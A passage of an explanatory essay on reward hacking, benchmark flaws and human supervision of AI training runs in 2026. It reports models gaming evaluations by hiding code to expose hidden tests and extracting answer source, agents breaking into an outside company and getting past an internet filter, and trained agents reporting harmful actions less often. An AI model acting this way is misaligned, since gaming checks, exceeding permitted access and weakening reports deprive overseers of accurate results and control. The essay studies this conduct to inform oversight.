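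The model in both studies had help discovering the cheats, and in Jose and Stastny's study another AI model judged the misbehaviour in invented scenarios. Their inoculation prompts worked, but they mention a separate replication that found no measurable benefit. The evidence best supports the point that a bad automatic reward can teach a model more than how to write bad code. This gives developers a reason to fix the reward early, whether people or programs find the fault.

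### How cheating changes a model's measured ability

A developer also needs to know how capable a system is, and cheating makes this harder to measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and estimated its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts cheating.

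| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The wording of the tasks and prompts may have affected how often it cheated. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

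More computation can't settle whether to use 11 hours or 270 hours, because the two figures measure different things. Finding hidden source code takes skill, so an evaluator interested in hacking might want to count it, but METR wanted to know whether the model could do the work. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in another OpenAI evaluation had broken into an outside company, apparently mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

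### The people behind automatic tests

OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show how often the people who write automatic tests choose the wrong things to check. Both benchmarks use problems from real software projects. The model gets a description of a bug or a feature, changes the code, and counts as successful if the code passes hidden tests.

SWE-bench Verified was already an attempt to fix such errors. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults.

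The tests for 35.5% of the audited problems required details that the description didn't specify. In one case, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. The tests for another 18.8% checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

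| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, agents and a researcher | SWE-Bench Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Examined closely | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of those examined | 59.4% | 70% | 87% |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362.

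The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 27.4% of its tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the set. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 14.4%. Some tests are so lenient that incomplete work passes. A model may also pass an unreasonably strict test because it remembers the original solution, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied answers from the projects' own histories.

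These benchmarks measure models, but developers also train models on tests taken from real projects. An overly strict test used as a reward would penalise correct solutions and favour a model that guessed the expected function name. The audits therefore suggest that an automatic reward still depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the tests.

The faulty tests are also a problem for the view that human judgement is the remedy. Programmers wrote them, and three experts per problem failed to remove them all. AI agents later found many of the faults, but engineers were better at noticing tests that checked too little, which they flagged in 9.4% of the whole set, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI says such flaws have become easier to find because better models can help inspect the tests.

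### Supplying the reward and supervising the run

Much of the argument about human involvement concerns who scores the system's outputs. People can hand over all the scoring and still supervise the training run by deciding what the system practises on, what it can access, and whether training should continue. People could never have supplied the millions of scores that DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed, but stopping a run takes only one decision.

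Supervision can still take a lot of work. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation, with one agent as chief executive and up to eight specialists, all sharing a reward that depended on the group's results. The researchers audited the training environments throughout the run and made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. The cheats they catalogued included leaked reference answers and tables of ready-made solutions.

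In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted reinforcement learning for safety reasons. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused training intended for deployment, and that the pause had lasted two weeks. It wrote in "Path to Astra" that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs". OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other tool-using training of its most capable models.

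A reward for solving tasks can't settle whether to pause or continue. An agent that gets past an internet filter may solve its task better and earn more reward. Someone has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and this isn't only a technical question, because other people would bear part of that risk. The case for human involvement is stronger here than for scoring answers because the decisions are few enough for people to make carefully, and continuing by mistake may do irreversible harm, whereas a mistaken pause usually wastes time and money.

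A supervisor's judgement also stays reliable for longer if the system isn't trained to satisfy it. If a developer keeps the best-behaved of eight saved versions of a model, the KL divergence, by analogy with best-of-n sampling, is log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2, and the distance (its square root) is only 1.1. A model trained for thousands of reinforcement learning steps can exploit a grader's mistakes much more thoroughly.

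This advantage disappears if developers train on everything the supervisor notices. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to hide its intentions. It was even somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

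People can also be too slow. The break-in at the software company Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not recognise until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report". A person's power to stop a run is of little use until that person knows something is wrong. Software can watch thousands of agents at once and could also stop the run, but people are harder to replace in deciding when it may start again.

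Training may even reduce the reporting that supervisors rely on. Zarov and colleagues tested whether their agents would take part in harmful actions and whether they would report those actions to humans. Almost all of the agents kept refusing to take part, but reporting declined during training in scenarios about a takeover and a cyberattack. In a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, it fell and then recovered. The researchers suspect reporting declined because nothing rewarded it, though they didn't test this. They plan to try rewarding it, but that would give agents a reason to produce whatever reports earn the reward, useful or not.

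The 2026 pauses support human authority over training, but they don't show that people should rate outputs. They also don't prove that only people could have decided to pause, since nobody has compared human supervisors with automated ones on the same runs.

### Can better graders and experience replace people?

Someone who wants fewer people in the loop can reply that most of these failures came from bad graders, and that developers should build better ones. Xiaomi's developers did this for MiMo-V2.6 by having a separate AI agent search the training environments for ways to cheat. They fixed the weaknesses it found and ran it again until it could no longer find a successful exploit. Jose and Stastny's patched environment prevented the cheating and the wider misbehaviour without human ratings.

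Developers can also make reward models more robust. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports using several together, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit mistakes that only one of them makes. As with panels of AI judges, this helps less when the models share a mistake.

These defences work best when someone can define cheating precisely. In *Countdown-Code*, the model cheats by changing a file, so a program that compares the file before and after will catch it every time. No such comparison can detect an answer that misleads by selecting only some of the true facts. Xiaomi's method also removes only the exploits that its cheating agent can find, and a model may get better at finding exploits during training. The agent also wouldn't find tests that reject correct work, because it looks only for ways to pass without doing the work.

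Silver and Sutton can reply that their reward isn't fixed, since the two-level scheme keeps adjusting it as consequences appear. The calculation for repeated retraining supports them in principle, because a goal that changes in response to new evidence can take a policy further than one that doesn't. Consequences may also reveal faults that tests miss, as when customers complain that a coding agent's program crashes even though it passed its tests.

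Byrnes's objections still apply. An agent may learn to game the complaints, or do serious harm before anyone complains. Both risks seem manageable for a coding agent that practises in an isolated copy of a program. They are much harder to manage for an agent that can reach the internet, as OpenAI's September incident shows.

When a person discovers a new way that agents cheat, they can often write a rule against it for a program to enforce. Human work would then decline if agents ran out of new tricks. That hadn't happened by June 2026, when METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any earlier public model. But the higher rate may partly reflect more tempting tasks or better detection, and it doesn't show how many of the tricks were new.
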